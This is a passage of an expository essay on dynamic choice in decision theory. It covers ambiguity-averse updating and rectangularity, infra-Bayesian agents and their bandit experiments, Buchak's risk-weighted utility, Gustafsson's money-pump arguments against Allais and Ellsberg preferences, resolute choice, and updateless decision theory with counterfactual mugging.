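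Now suppose that the agent receives $100 if the ball is yellow, and that otherwise it will hear "not yellow" and then bet $100 on red or black. Beforehand it plans to bet on black. After hearing "not yellow", it updates each distribution in its set by Bayes' rule. The probability of red is now between 1/3, if all 60 of the other balls are black, and 1, if none are. The probability of black is between 0 and 2/3. The worst case is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so the agent abandons its plan and bets on red.

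Black looked safe because the payment on yellow made up for any shortage of black balls, but the announcement removes that protection. If the agent foresees this and values money linearly, it will pay up to $33 to bet before the announcement, because this raises its worst-case expected winnings from $33 to $67. It is averse to information for the same reason as the Allais agent.

### Restricting the set

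Epstein and Schneider (2003) showed when an agent with a set of probability distributions keeps to its plans. If it judges acts by their worst case at every stage, it is dynamically consistent if and only if the set is rectangular and it updates every distribution in the set by Bayes' rule. A set is rectangular if combining one member's probabilities for an announcement with another member's probabilities after that announcement always gives a distribution already in the set.

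The set for the urn fails this test. If there are no yellow balls, the announcement "not yellow" is certain. If there are no black balls, red is certain after that announcement. Combining these two probabilities gives a distribution in which red has probability 1, although only a third of the balls are red. The opposite combination gives red probability 1/9. To make the set rectangular, the agent would have to add both distributions and everything between them.

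With the larger set, the worst-case probability of winning a bet on black and yellow drops from 2/3 to 0, while the worst case for red and yellow stays at 1/3. The agent therefore plans to bet on red and keeps to that plan after the announcement. It is now consistent, but it no longer shows Ellsberg's pattern, and its set no longer reflects its knowledge that exactly a third of the balls are red.

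Rectangularity also depends on the order in which information arrives. If the agent first learns whether the ball is red, the original set is already rectangular, because every distribution in it gives red the same probability. The condition therefore suits problems in which the modeller can fix the order of announcements from the start. Economists have since looked for counterparts in other theories of choice under unknown odds. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko found one for agents that assign probabilities to the distributions themselves but dislike variation between them, in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (2022; published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2025).

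### Updating to fit the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, kept both Ellsberg's pattern and dynamic consistency by changing how the agent updates. After an observation, the agent applies Bayes' rule to only some of the distributions in its set. Which distributions it updates depends on its preferences, the event it has observed and the choice problem it faced at the start.

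In the urn problem, the agent could drop every distribution with fewer than 20 black balls. After the announcement, the worst case for black is then 20 out of 50, or 0.4, and the worst case for red is still 30 out of 90. The agent prefers black, as it had planned. If yellow had paid nothing, the agent would have planned to bet on red and could have kept the whole set of distributions. The conclusions it draws from the same announcement therefore depend on a payment it can no longer receive.

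This violates separability, as Machina's rule does for known probabilities. It also makes updating more complicated, since the agent has to remember its original problem. *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom, 2011) gives algorithms for the calculation, so the difficulty is more philosophical than practical. Dropping the possibility that the urn contains ten black balls seems odd as a change of belief, because the announcement did not rule it out.

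### Sophistication and the objection of 2009

The economist Marciano Siniscalchi derived a counterpart of rectangularity for another model of ambiguity (Siniscalchi 2011), but in separate work he defended agents that need not be dynamically consistent. Such an agent updates all its distributions and plans as a sophisticated chooser. In the urn problem it expects to bet on red, so it values the staged problem at 1/3 and would pay to bet early. It keeps separability and Ellsberg's pattern, but information can make it worse off.

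In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature: A Critical Assessment* (2009), the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued that these consequences count against treating Ellsberg's choices as rational. An agent that makes them over time must behave in ways that most economists would call absurd, such as refusing free information or letting sunk costs affect its decisions. The sophisticated agent refuses free information, and Hanany and Klibanoff's agent does something like honoring sunk costs when its bet depends on what yellow would have paid. Al-Najjar and Weinstein also objected that a set of distributions without a useful rule for updating is not what economists normally mean by beliefs. They thought that people make Ellsberg's choices out of habit, because in ordinary life someone who offers a bet with unknown odds may have rigged it, and people carry this suspicion into experiments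 where it doesn't apply.

Siniscalchi replied that refusing information is not absurd when accepting it means losing the ability to commit. By betting early, the agent secures a 2/3 chance of winning that it knows it would otherwise give up. This explains the refusal well and fits Wakker's own later remark about his result. But it does not show that the agent should have preferences that make commitment so valuable. An expected-utility maximiser faces no trade-off between information and commitment in this problem, which is Al-Najjar and Weinstein's point.

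Their explanation of the experiments is less convincing. Suspicion may explain why many people avoid unknown odds, but that doesn't show that someone who trusts the experimenter must settle on one exact probability for black. The symmetry between black and yellow suggests 1/3, but many real problems have no such symmetry.

### Carrying value forward from what did not happen

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision-making that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020. It is meant for agents whose environment is too complex to appear among their hypotheses. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) presents this as the theory's main motivation. A hypothesis may specify only that every other digit in a sequence is 0 and leave the rest open. The agent then chooses the policy with the best worst case over all the environments that fit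 the hypothesis.

Kosoy and Appel's *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) motivates its update rule with the problem that the urn illustrates. In their example, an agent sees how a fair coin lands, says "heads" or "tails", and receives a reward that depends on which of two environments it is in. The agent has no probabilities for the environments.

- In Copy, it gets 1 if its answer matches the coin and 0 otherwise.
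- In Reverse Heads, it gets 0.5 whenever the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

Before the toss, always saying "tails" is worth 0.5 in Copy and 0.75 in Reverse Heads. Matching the coin is worth 1 in Copy but 0.25 in Reverse Heads. Always saying "tails" therefore has the better worst case, 0.5 against 0.25.

Suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent updates each environment separately and forgets what would have happened on tails, either answer could get it 0, so it no longer has a reason to say "tails". The infra-Bayesian agent also keeps a number for each environment, equal to the expected reward from the branch that did not happen. Since it would have said "tails" on tails, this number is half of 1 in Copy and half of 0.5 in Reverse Heads.

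| Environment | Carried forward from tails | Total if it says "heads" | Total if it says "tails" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.50 | 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00 | 0.50 + 0 = 0.50 |
| Reverse Heads | 0.25 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 + 0.50 = 0.75 |
| Worst case | | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The totals are the same as before the toss, so the agent says "tails", as it had planned.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, state the rule compactly. Each member of the agent's set is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is a weight and b is the value carried forward. After an observation L, the pair becomes

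(λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)).

L is 1 on the histories that fit the observation and 0 on the others, so μL is the part of the distribution that remains. The function g gives the reward the agent would have received on each history, and μ((1 − L)g) is the expected reward from the histories the observation rules out. The agent then rescales the whole set, which does not change how it ranks its options. If the set contains only one distribution, b adds the same constant to every option and the update reduces to Bayes' rule.

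The rule waits until the end to rescale the part of each distribution consistent with the observation, so a distribution that made the observation likely keeps more weight than one that made it unlikely. Updating each distribution separately would discard this difference, even if the two probabilities were 50 per cent and 1 per cent.

The same calculation restores the original plan for the urn. Suppose $100 is worth 1 and black has probability b. After hearing "not yellow", the agent carries forward 2/3 − b for the yellow balls. Betting on black is then worth b + 2/3 − b = 2/3, whatever b is. Betting on red is worth 1/3 + 2/3 − b = 1 − b, which can be as low as 1/3. So the agent bets on black, without acting as if it had ruled out any number of black balls.

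Earlier rules had come close to this. Wang (2003) reports a result by Gilboa and Schmeidler for a related theory, in which an agent distorts probabilities instead of using a set of them. For its preferences to keep the same form after an update, certain updating rules must treat the unrealised event as if it would have paid either the most or the least possible. Infra-Bayesianism can use what the plan would really have paid because it attaches the number b to each distribution. This requires the agent to know what it would have done in the other branches and to give up separability. It also leaves unanswered the objection that a payment which can no longer occur should have no influence.

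### From theory to algorithms

Recent work has mostly been about how such agents can learn. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) applied credal sets to bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options ("arms") and observes the reward. Appel and Kosoy (2025) continued this work in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*.

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learner. It handles only small problems in which the agent's actions do not change its later situation. In one test, the agent chooses between two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, but it does not know which is which. In risky worlds, the better arm also has some chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm is better but not to whether the world is risky. Aryal and colleagues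 compared it with Bayesian agents by their regret, which is how far an agent falls short of what it could have expected if it had known which world it was in.

| Worlds | Agent | Median final regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian that expects 99% risky | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian that expects 1% risky | 609.6 |
| 99% safe | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 99% safe | Bayesian that expects 1% risky | 0.4 |

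The infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian agent that is badly wrong about the risk, but no better than one that is right. Its caution greatly reduces its performance when most worlds are safe. The experiments do not compare the infra-Bayesian update with updating each distribution separately, so they provide little evidence about the benefit of carrying value forward.

In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) asked how much computation this kind of learning needs. In their setting, each hypothesis assigns a credal set to every arm. In each round, an adversary picks a distribution from the true hypothesis's set, and the learner sees an outcome drawn from it. Regret is the gap between the learner's reward and the best reward that someone who knew the true hypothesis, but not the adversary's choices, could guarantee. For a case with linear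 rewards and constraints, they found a polynomial-time algorithm whose total regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. They also proved that several slightly more general versions are NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists for them unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

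## Risk-weighted utility and the renewed money-pump argument, 2013 to 2022

Infra-Bayesian agents plan for the worst case because they do not know which probabilities are right. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak argued that even an agent that knows every probability may reasonably give more weight to the worse results of a gamble than to the better ones. Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, applies the rank-dependent formula to the agent's own degrees of belief.

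### Risk as a third attitude

In expected utility theory, preferences depend on how much the agent values each outcome and how likely it thinks each outcome is. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, adds a third attitude, the weight the agent gives to what happens in worse states compared with better ones. Her example is Rhoda, who squares probabilities as the Allais agent does. Suppose Rhoda can bet on heads or on tails, with a utility of 100 if she wins and 0 if she loses, or decline and get 50. An expected-utility maximiser values all three options at 50. Rhoda values each bet at 25, so she declines.

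For Buchak, decision theory is about choosing good means to one's ends. Two people may agree about how good each prize is and how likely it is, yet disagree about whether a gamble is a good means, because one cares more about guaranteeing a minimum outcome. She thinks the standard arguments for expected utility are too weak to show that either person is irrational.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew raised two objections. In one, he treats Rhoda's numbers as estimates of what each option will turn out to be worth. Whichever way the coin lands, one bet pays 100 and the other pays 0, so Rhoda's squared errors add up to 75² + 25² = 6,250. The expected-utility maximiser's add up to 50² + 50² = 5,000, so its estimates are closer to the truth in every state. Buchak replies that Rhoda is ranking means to her ends, not forecasting results, and that Rhoda minds errors about bad results more than errors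 about good ones. But she admits that a disadvantage of her theory is that it cannot portray an agent as simply trying to estimate the values of its options accurately.

Pettigrew's other objection is that Rhoda maximises expected utility if we describe the outcomes more finely. We can treat "$1M as a prize in Gamble 2" as a separate outcome and give it a utility that already includes the weighting. For the Allais agent, nothing, $1M and $5M would then have utilities of 0, 1.09 and 0.2 within Gamble 2. Their probability-weighted average is 0.9901, as it should be, but $5M now ranks below $1M. Adding 10 to all the original utilities changes none of the agent's preferences, but it changes the new utilities to 19.9, 11.99 and 1.2, so winning nothing ranks highest. Buchak makes the same point with a different gamble and concludes that these numbers mix two separate attitudes. If she is right,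 a critic cannot reinterpret the agent as maximising expected utility and has to show that the preferences are irrational.

### Briggs's example

Buchak agrees that it is irrational to follow a dominated plan, meaning one that is worse in every state than another plan the agent could have followed. A naive Rhoda would sometimes follow such a plan, but Buchak claims that a sophisticated or resolute Rhoda would not. Briggs (2015), in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, replied that preferences like Rhoda's can lead an agent to adopt a dominated plan. They disagree about the sophisticated chooser, since Briggs does not challenge Buchak's claim about the resolute one.

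Briggs's lecture slides *Risk* (2014) give two examples with Savage's 100 tickets. The prizes in Gambles 1 and 2 are now 0, 1,000 and 2,000, which are the Allais agent's utilities multiplied by 1,000. The agent therefore values the gambles at 1,000 and 990.1.

In one example, the agent can take Gamble 2 with a bonus of 1 or keep Gamble 1. If it keeps Gamble 1 and the ticket is one of the first 11, it can switch to Gamble 2, but without the bonus. A naive chooser keeps Gamble 1 and later switches, so it ends up with Gamble 2 and no bonus. A sophisticated chooser foresees the switch and takes Gamble 2 with the bonus at the start.

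The second example catches the sophisticated chooser too.

```
The agent chooses
 |-- learns whether the ticket is above 11, and gets a bonus of 1
 |     |-- tickets 12 to 100: 1,001
 |     |-- tickets 1 to 11: the agent chooses
 |           |-- 1,001 for certain
 |           |-- 1 on ticket 1, 2,001 on tickets 2 to 11
 |
 |-- learns nothing and gets no bonus: the agent chooses
       |-- Gamble 1
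       |-- Gamble 2
```

If the agent learned that the ticket was one of the first 11, it would value the risky option at about 1,654 and choose it over the sure 1,001. Accepting the information therefore amounts to choosing Gamble 2 with the bonus, which the agent values at 991.1, so it prefers to learn nothing and take Gamble 1, which it values at 1,000. On every ticket it gets 1,000, but it could have had 1,001 by accepting the information and then taking the sure prize. Unlike Wakker's agent, which refused free information, this agent refuses information it would be paid to hear.

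Buchak answers that the better plan was not available to the agent, Rhoda. Someone without a coupon does nothing wrong by buying a baseball ticket at full price, even though a coupon would have saved them a dollar wherever they sat. Briggs thinks the better plan was available to Rhoda, because it consists of two choices and she can make each of them when the time comes.

According to Buchak, whether this is enough depends on what an agent is. On one view, an agent is a series of momentary selves, each of which can influence later selves only as it might influence other people. No single self can choose "listen and take the sure prize", because the first self can only choose to listen, and the second will take the risky option. On the other view, the agent exists over time and chooses whole plans. But such an agent has a reason to be resolute, and a resolute Rhoda gets her 1,001. Buchak sees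 no good reason to combine sophisticated choice with the claim that the better plan was available.

She compares the momentary selves to two players in a game. Both would prefer the 1,001 to the result they get, but neither can bring it about alone. Game theorists usually call such results unfortunate without calling the players irrational. Gustafsson rejects a similar defence by the philosopher Brian Hedden. He points out that the players in the Prisoner's Dilemma want different things, whereas an agent's successive selves have the same preferences and know what the earlier ones did, so they should be able to coordinate. This reply is weaker against the Allais agent, because its selves disagree about what to do if one of the first 11 tickets comes up. They rank lotteries by the same formula, but the earlier self considers 100 tickets and the later one only 11.

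Buchak concedes that anyone who accepts sophisticated choice and thinks it irrational to end up like Briggs's agent must reject her theory. She suggests that resolute choice may be the better defence if a person's successive selves are unified in a way that separate people are not.

### A pump that works through foresight

Briggs's agent forgoes a bonus. The agent in Gustafsson's pump against violators pays a fee, and it does so because it looks ahead.

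Suppose the Allais agent holds $1M for certain. An exploiter tells it in advance about two offers. The agent can pay a small fee now and receive no further offer. If it refuses, someone will draw one of the 100 tickets, and if the ticket's number is 11 or lower, the exploiter will offer to exchange the $1M for lottery B, the 10/11 chance of $5M.

```
The agent holds $1M and chooses
 |-- pays: $1M less the fee
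 |-- refuses, and someone draws a ticket
      |-- tickets 12 to 100: $1M
      |-- tickets 1 to 11: the agent chooses
            |-- keeps the $1M
            |-- swaps it for B
```

With a fee of 0.005 in utility, the three plans compare as follows.

| Plan | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pay at once | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
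| Refuse, then swap | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.9901 |

The agent knows that it would swap if one of the first 11 tickets were drawn, so refusing the first offer would leave it with Gamble 2. It therefore pays to remove the later offer, and would have paid any fee below 0.0099 to do so. Whichever ticket is drawn, it ends up with $1M less the fee, when it could have kept the $1M by refusing both offers.

An agent without foresight would lose nothing at the first step, since it would see no reason to pay to keep what it already has. An agent with foresight pays to avoid an exchange it expects to accept, so Green's result about agents that start with a sure sum does not protect it. It could escape the two-payment pump by refusing at the start, but here refusing exposes it to the later offer.

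The exploiter must be able to deliver B, which is worth far more money on average than the million he would get for it. But he never has to make the exchange, because the agent pays him not to offer it.

Backward induction sometimes requires an agent to assume that it would choose rationally at a point it could reach only by choosing irrationally. This pump avoids that weakness. The recommended move, paying the fee, ends the decision problem, so a shorter argument is enough. Suppose that refusing the fee were rational. The agent could then reach the later choice without making a mistake, so it should expect to choose rationally there, which means swapping. Refusing would therefore give it Gamble 2, which it likes less than paying, so refusing is not rational.

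Gustafsson anticipates the objection about availability. He agrees that paying is a sensible first move for someone with such preferences, but he blames the preferences, since they are why the agent cannot rely on itself to keep what it has. This does not fully answer Buchak, because Gustafsson's principle against exploitation applies to a payment only if the agent could have followed the free plan, and anyone who sees an agent as a series of momentary selves can deny that it could.

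The argument also needs the principle that if certain preferences would force an agent into irrationality in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation. Given this principle, the agent's likelihood of meeting an exploiter does not matter, though Green had thought it did.

Gustafsson counts paying as a sign of irrationality, but not forgoing a sure gain, because even an expected-utility maximiser may have to forgo one. Suppose an exploiter makes an endless series of offers, each adding to the agent's winnings, but takes everything back and charges a fee if the agent never stops. An agent that always prefers more money has to stop somewhere, and wherever it stops, it could have had more. This problem does not arise in Briggs's example, which has only a few choices, but it shows why forgoing a sure gain cannot be a general test of irrationality.

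### The pump against Allais and Ellsberg preferences

The upfront pump works on the Allais agent because the agent prefers B to a sure million. Someone with Allais's pattern may instead be indifferent between the two, so Gustafsson adds an opening offer to Raiffa's tree to cover that case.

The agent starts with a combined gamble that gives it Gamble 2 if a fair coin lands heads and Gamble 3 if it lands tails. After heads it can pay a fee of 0.002 to switch to Gamble 1, and after tails it can pay the same fee to switch to Gamble 4. Before the toss, it can pay a fee of 0.001 to rule out both offers.

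| What the agent does | Value before the toss |
|---|---|
| Refuses every offer | 0.305 |
| Pays 0.001 before the toss | 0.304 |
| Waits, then pays 0.002 for the switch | 0.303 |

As in Raiffa's tree, the Allais agent would switch after either result and end up with its original odds. Waiting would gain it nothing and cost it the higher fee, so it pays the lower fee instead. Unlike in Raiffa's tree, it keeps its original gamble and is 0.001 worse off in every state.

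The pump works the same way on an agent with Ellsberg's preferences. Suppose the agent starts with a bet on black if the coin lands heads and a bet on red or yellow if it lands tails, which together give an even chance of $100 whatever the colour of the ball. If it judges bets by their worst case and values money linearly, it would pay $2 after either result to switch to a bet with known odds. Before the toss, it foresees that switching would leave it with another even chance of $100, less $2, so it pays $1 to keep the original bets.

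This argument needs one more assumption than the upfront pump. The agent must prefer gamble A to gamble B if every prize in B has an equally likely and better counterpart in A. Gustafsson notes that Buchak accepts a stronger dominance principle, so she cannot reject his argument by denying this assumption.

### Three versions of independence

The upfront pump works only against agents whose preferences reverse. An agent that prefers X to Y might become indifferent when both are mixed with Z. Such an agent violates the independence axiom used in the standard theorem but has no reason to pay the exploiter. Gustafsson therefore separates three versions of independence. His arguments for all three assume separability, backward induction and the principle against exploitation. They also assume that an agent with a strict preference would accept some small loss to get the option it prefers.

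| Version | What it requires | Further assumptions of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Weak strict-preference | If the agent prefers X to Y, it does not prefer the mixture with Y to the mixture with X | None |
| Strong strict-preference | If the agent prefers X to Y, it prefers the mixture with X to the mixture with Y | Completeness, transitivity, and that making one branch of a lottery worse makes the lottery worse |
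| Biconditional weak-preference | X is at least as good as Y exactly when the mixture with X is at least as good as the mixture with Y | The same, and that a lottery is always worse after a sure loss |

The argument for the middle version turns indifference into a reversal of preference. Suppose the agent prefers X to Y but is indifferent between the two mixtures. If X becomes slightly worse, the agent can still prefer it to Y, but will now prefer the mixture with Y to the mixture with X. The exploiter can charge the agent for this reversal. A similar step covers agents that are indifferent between X and Y but not between the mixtures.

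These extra assumptions matter because the weakest version does not lead to expected utility, even together with the other three axioms. Gustafsson proves this with an invented theory, Cancelling Utility Theory, in which outcomes are good, neutral or cancelling. A lottery's value is its chance of a good outcome minus its chance of a cancelling one, or 0 if that difference is negative. An agent that follows the theory prefers a good outcome, worth 1, to a neutral one, worth 0. If each is mixed with a cancelling outcome at even odds, both mixtures are worth 0 and the agent is indifferent between them. Mixing never reverses the agent's preferences, and they even satisfy the condition that rules out Allais and Ellsberg preferences, but the agent does not maximise expected utility.

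The case for the full theory is weaker than the case against the Allais pattern, because the full theory also requires complete preferences. In 2020, Gustafsson thought that arguments based on choices made in stages probably could not establish completeness. His 2022 book gives a money-pump argument for completeness, but that argument depends on further assumptions about how an agent should treat options it cannot rank.

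### Six ways to be resolute

A resolute Allais agent refuses to pay at the start, refuses the swap if one of the first 11 tickets comes up, and keeps its million. McClennen defended such agents in 1990. Gustafsson finds six accounts in the literature of what happens when the agent faces the swap, and he accepts none of them.

An agent following its plan may turn down B even though it prefers B at that moment. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because the agent's preferences already include everything it cares about. A defender can reply that the plan saved the agent from paying the fee. Gustafsson answers that this was a reason to adopt the plan, but the agent no longer has to choose between following the plan and paying the fee. It now has to choose between B and what the plan would give it, and it prefers B.

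The agent might instead change its preferences when it makes the plan, so that it no longer wants B. It then keeps its money, but Gustafsson counts this as a success for his argument because the agent had to give up the preferences he was criticising. He adds that changing preferences is an extra option at the start, which the decision tree has to show. The exploiter's problem can then attach a cost to that option. If this cost is greater than the 0.005 fee, the agent pays the fee as before.

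An agent that constrains itself so that it can no longer swap runs into the same difficulty. Ulysses had a mast to be tied to, but the agent in the original problem has no comparable way to bind itself. If the plan alone is supposed to constrain the agent, the account also conflicts with ordinary experience, since people can break the plans they make.

Some defenders instead give the agent a second-order preference for being steadfast, which outweighs its preference for B. But the axioms apply to the agent's overall preferences, which include any preference for steadfastness. The proposal then becomes the fifth one, in which the outcomes include whether the agent kept to its plan. The agent would choose between "$1M, having kept to the plan" and "B, having broken it", and could prefer the first without contradiction.

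Gustafsson concedes that with such outcomes the tree his pump requires may no longer be possible, but he objects to the preference itself. Once the draw has ruled out the other tickets, he sees no reason to care about a plan merely because one adopted it. He also sees no reason to care for its own sake about not having been exploited, since the chance to avoid the fee is by then a sunk cost. He acknowledges that restricting what a rational agent may care about goes beyond formal decision theory, but he cites John Broome's argument that without some such limits no choice would ever count as irrational. Still, many people value keeping their resolutions, and it is hard to see why they must be irrational. The proposal has a different weakness as a defence of violators, because an agent with these richer outcomes may not violate independence at all.

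On the last account, the agent follows its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. This does not help the Allais agent, which strictly prefers B when the time comes, but it protects agents with incomplete preferences, because they can stick to a plan whenever they have no preference either way. If rationality requires them to do so, Gustafsson's argument for completeness fails, and with it his argument for the stronger versions of independence. He replies that it does not seem irrational for an agent to drop a plan it does not prefer to follow.

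### Preferences over whole plans

Given these objections, a resolute violator that turns down B seems either to act against its preferences or to have different preferences from the ones it set out to defend.

Defenders can answer that the agent never had the preference in question. The Allais agent prefers B to a sure million when there were never any other possibilities. If it follows Machina's rule, it still counts the other 89 tickets after the draw, so it wants to keep the million throughout. The agent in the 2026 post *On The Independence Axiom* similarly ranks whole plans. Such an agent does not have to overcome a temptation or change its mind.

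The answer conflicts with separability. Gustafsson predicts that the agent would swap, and he charges that an agent who keeps the million acts against its preferences. Both claims assume that only the 11 remaining tickets count. In a discussion of completeness on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gustafsson described his case as having two parts, a pump that relies on separability and a defence of separability. *On Money-Pump Arguments*, a post on a personal blog, objects that his arguments against resolute choice assume separability, the principle they are supposed to defend. That objection is fair when applied to the charge of acting against one's preferences. But his objections to agents that change or constrain themselves mainly concern which options belong in the decision tree, and they would stand without separability.

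The comparison with sunk costs doesn't settle the matter either. People who finish a bad meal because they paid for it usually end up worse off by any standard. But an Allais agent that still counts the 89 tickets gets the lottery it ranked highest at the start, and would do worse by that initial ranking if it ignored them.

In 2020 the philosopher Johanna Thoma argued that money-pump arguments mix two standards for judging an agent. By the first, the agent should always bring about whichever of its remaining prospects it now prefers, which supports backward induction. By the second, it should do well by its preferences over the prospects it had at the start, which explains why ending up with a dominated plan is bad. Once one of the first 11 tickets is drawn, the Allais agent should take B by the first standard and keep the million by the second. Gustafsson replies that an agent that has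 to violate one of the standards is irrational, and that the two never conflict for an expected-utility maximiser. But his reply succeeds only if rationality requires meeting both standards. Someone who accepts just one can say that the agent should follow it and does nothing wrong by breaking the other.

*On Money-Pump Arguments* raises a further objection about what an agent values. An agent that pays to travel from one city to the next and ends up where it started may have wanted the journey, in which case it has not wasted its money. But if a critic may always redescribe what the agent wanted, no behaviour could count against any preferences, as Broome had pointed out.

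The post's main objection is that separability is false because some decision problems reward agents that reject it. On this view, an agent may have to choose as if it were also choosing for versions of itself in branches that did not happen. The Allais agent would then have a reason, independent of its attitude to risk, to keep counting the 89 tickets. The decision problems offered as evidence come from work on updateless agents.

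## Updateless agents and reflective stability, 2009 to 2022

An agent is reflectively stable if it would not rewrite its preferences or decision rule even if it could do so for free. The sophisticated Allais agent fails this test in the upfront pump. It holds $1M and pays 0.005 in utility to prevent a later offer of lottery B, because it knows it would accept. If it could change itself before the draw to refuse B, it would keep the whole million, for a utility of 1 instead of 0.995. It would therefore make the change, and would pay up to 0.005 to do so.

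The agent wants to stop choosing separably, which would not make it obey the independence axiom. It does better by keeping its ranking of lotteries and making sure that it carries out the plan it ranks highest, as an agent that follows Machina's rule does. If it instead became an expected-utility maximiser with its present utilities of 0, 1 and 2, it would still swap the million for B after the draw and end up with Gamble 2, which it now values at only 0.9901.

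A Bayesian expected-utility maximiser has no such conflict with its later self in an ordinary decision tree. Galanis (2019) notes in *Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information and Subjective Beliefs* that expected utility with Bayesian updating is compatible with both separability and dynamic consistency. This would favour the axiom if agents faced only ordinary trees. From 2009, however, contributors to the forum LessWrong discussed problems in which what an agent would do in one possible world affects what it receives in another.

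### Copies and possible worlds

Independence lets an agent evaluate a choice in one possible world without considering what happens in the others. In *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009), Wei Dai accepted this when the agent does not know which world is actual, since only one of them is. Dai doubted that it makes sense for indexical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about where or when one is within a world. When an agent does not know which of two locations it is at, both are real, and events at one can affect the other or affect how much the agent cares about what happens at the other.

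In his example, someone copies a sleeping person, and the original and the copy wake up in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. Both want at least one of them to receive a vaccine that works, so both press C.

C looks like an even mixture of A and B to someone who does not know whether they are the original, yet it is better than either. This seems to violate independence, because mixing two equally good options should never produce a better one. Dai attributes the apparent violation to treating "I receive vaccine A" as an outcome with its own utility, when its value depends on what the other person receives. If the outcomes describe both people, each button has the same outcome in both rooms, and the probability of being the original no longer matters.

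The second description also removes the apparent violation of the axiom. Suppose exactly one vaccine works, and each is equally likely to work. Buttons A and B then each succeed with probability 1/2 and C succeeds for certain, so an expected-utility maximiser presses C. The example is a good reason not to divide outcomes by location, but it is not a counterexample to independence for lotteries over complete outcomes.

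In the comments, Vladimir Nesov extended Dai's point to every kind of uncertainty, arguing that agents in different possible worlds can trade with each other. A later reply illustrates this with a coin toss that decides which of two agents will exist. Each agent can produce either 1 unit of what it values or 3 units of what the other values. Before the toss, each can expect half a unit if both produce what they value themselves, or one and a half units if both produce what the other values. The two never meet, so the trade works only if each can predict what the other would do.

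Dai noticed that if all sufficiently reflective agents made bargains like this, they might end up with the same compromise preferences, which need not be those of an expected-utility maximiser. One critic objected that possible futures seem to interact only when the modeller has represented them incorrectly, which is no reason to fault the standard theory.

### Counterfactual mugging

The best-known case of such an interaction is in Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict what people would do, has tossed a fair coin. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would hand over $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, and Omega asks for the $100. The agent had never heard of the game before the toss and will never meet Omega again.

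Paying now brings the agent nothing. Before the toss, however, the policy of paying was worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950,

while the policy of refusing was worth nothing. An agent that had known about the game could have signed a contract that fined it $1,000 for refusing. Nesov ruled this out by letting the agent learn of the game only after the toss, so that everything depends on how it makes decisions.

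An updating expected-utility maximiser compares losing $100 with losing nothing, and refuses to pay. But if it values money linearly and thinks about the game before the toss, it would pay up to $4,950 to become an agent that hands over the $100. It satisfies all four axioms but would still rewrite itself, as the sophisticated Allais agent would.

Commenters disagreed about whether paying is sensible. One compared the problem to a lottery with two tickets left, priced at $100 each, and a prize of $10,000. A neighbour buys one for a friend who is out, the ticket loses, and he asks for his $100 back. Most people would feel they owed him the money. Others replied that friendship and the hope of future favours explain that feeling, and neither applies to Omega.

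A sceptic in the discussion of Dai's post reduced the dispute to two programming tasks. In one, a program that prints "1" loses $100. In the other, a program that prints "1" gains $10,000 or loses $100 with equal probability. Each task has an obvious answer, and the sceptic saw no reason to look for a single program that does well at both. People who would pay Omega think the agent still faces the second task after it has seen the coin.

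In Nesov's game, refusing leaves the agent $100 better off on tails, so it is not a dominated plan. It is dominated in a symmetric version that other contributors devised later, in which Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands and pays $10,000 if it predicts the agent would have paid after the other result. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 in both cases, and one that always refuses gains nothing. An updating agent might pay in this version if it treats its choice as evidence of what it would have done after the other result. That reasoning gives it no reason to pay in the original game, where it already knows it cannot get the $10,000.

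### Choosing a policy without updating

When Dai asked what kind of decision theory could handle such cases, Nesov suggested making one choice between whole strategies, with the restriction that an agent must act the same way in situations it cannot tell apart. About two months later, Dai published updateless decision theory. An updateless agent chooses a policy, which is a function π from everything it might observe to what it then does. In the expected-utility version, it picks the policy with the highest value of

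Σ P(w) · u(w, π),

where the sum runs over the possible worlds w, P(w) is the probability the agent gave to w before it observed anything, and u(w, π) is the utility of what happens in w if the agent follows π. According to *updateless decision theory*, an explanatory post, the theory assesses consequences in the way evidential decision theory does, by asking what to expect given that the agent makes a certain choice. Omega's payment therefore counts as a consequence of the policy, even though the agent's action on tails does not cause it.

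In many problems, an updateless agent does exactly what an updating one would do. Suppose that what the agent gets in each world depends only on how it responds to what it observes there. The sum then splits into a separate part for each observation o:

Σ P(o) · [Σ P(w | o) · u(w, π(o))].

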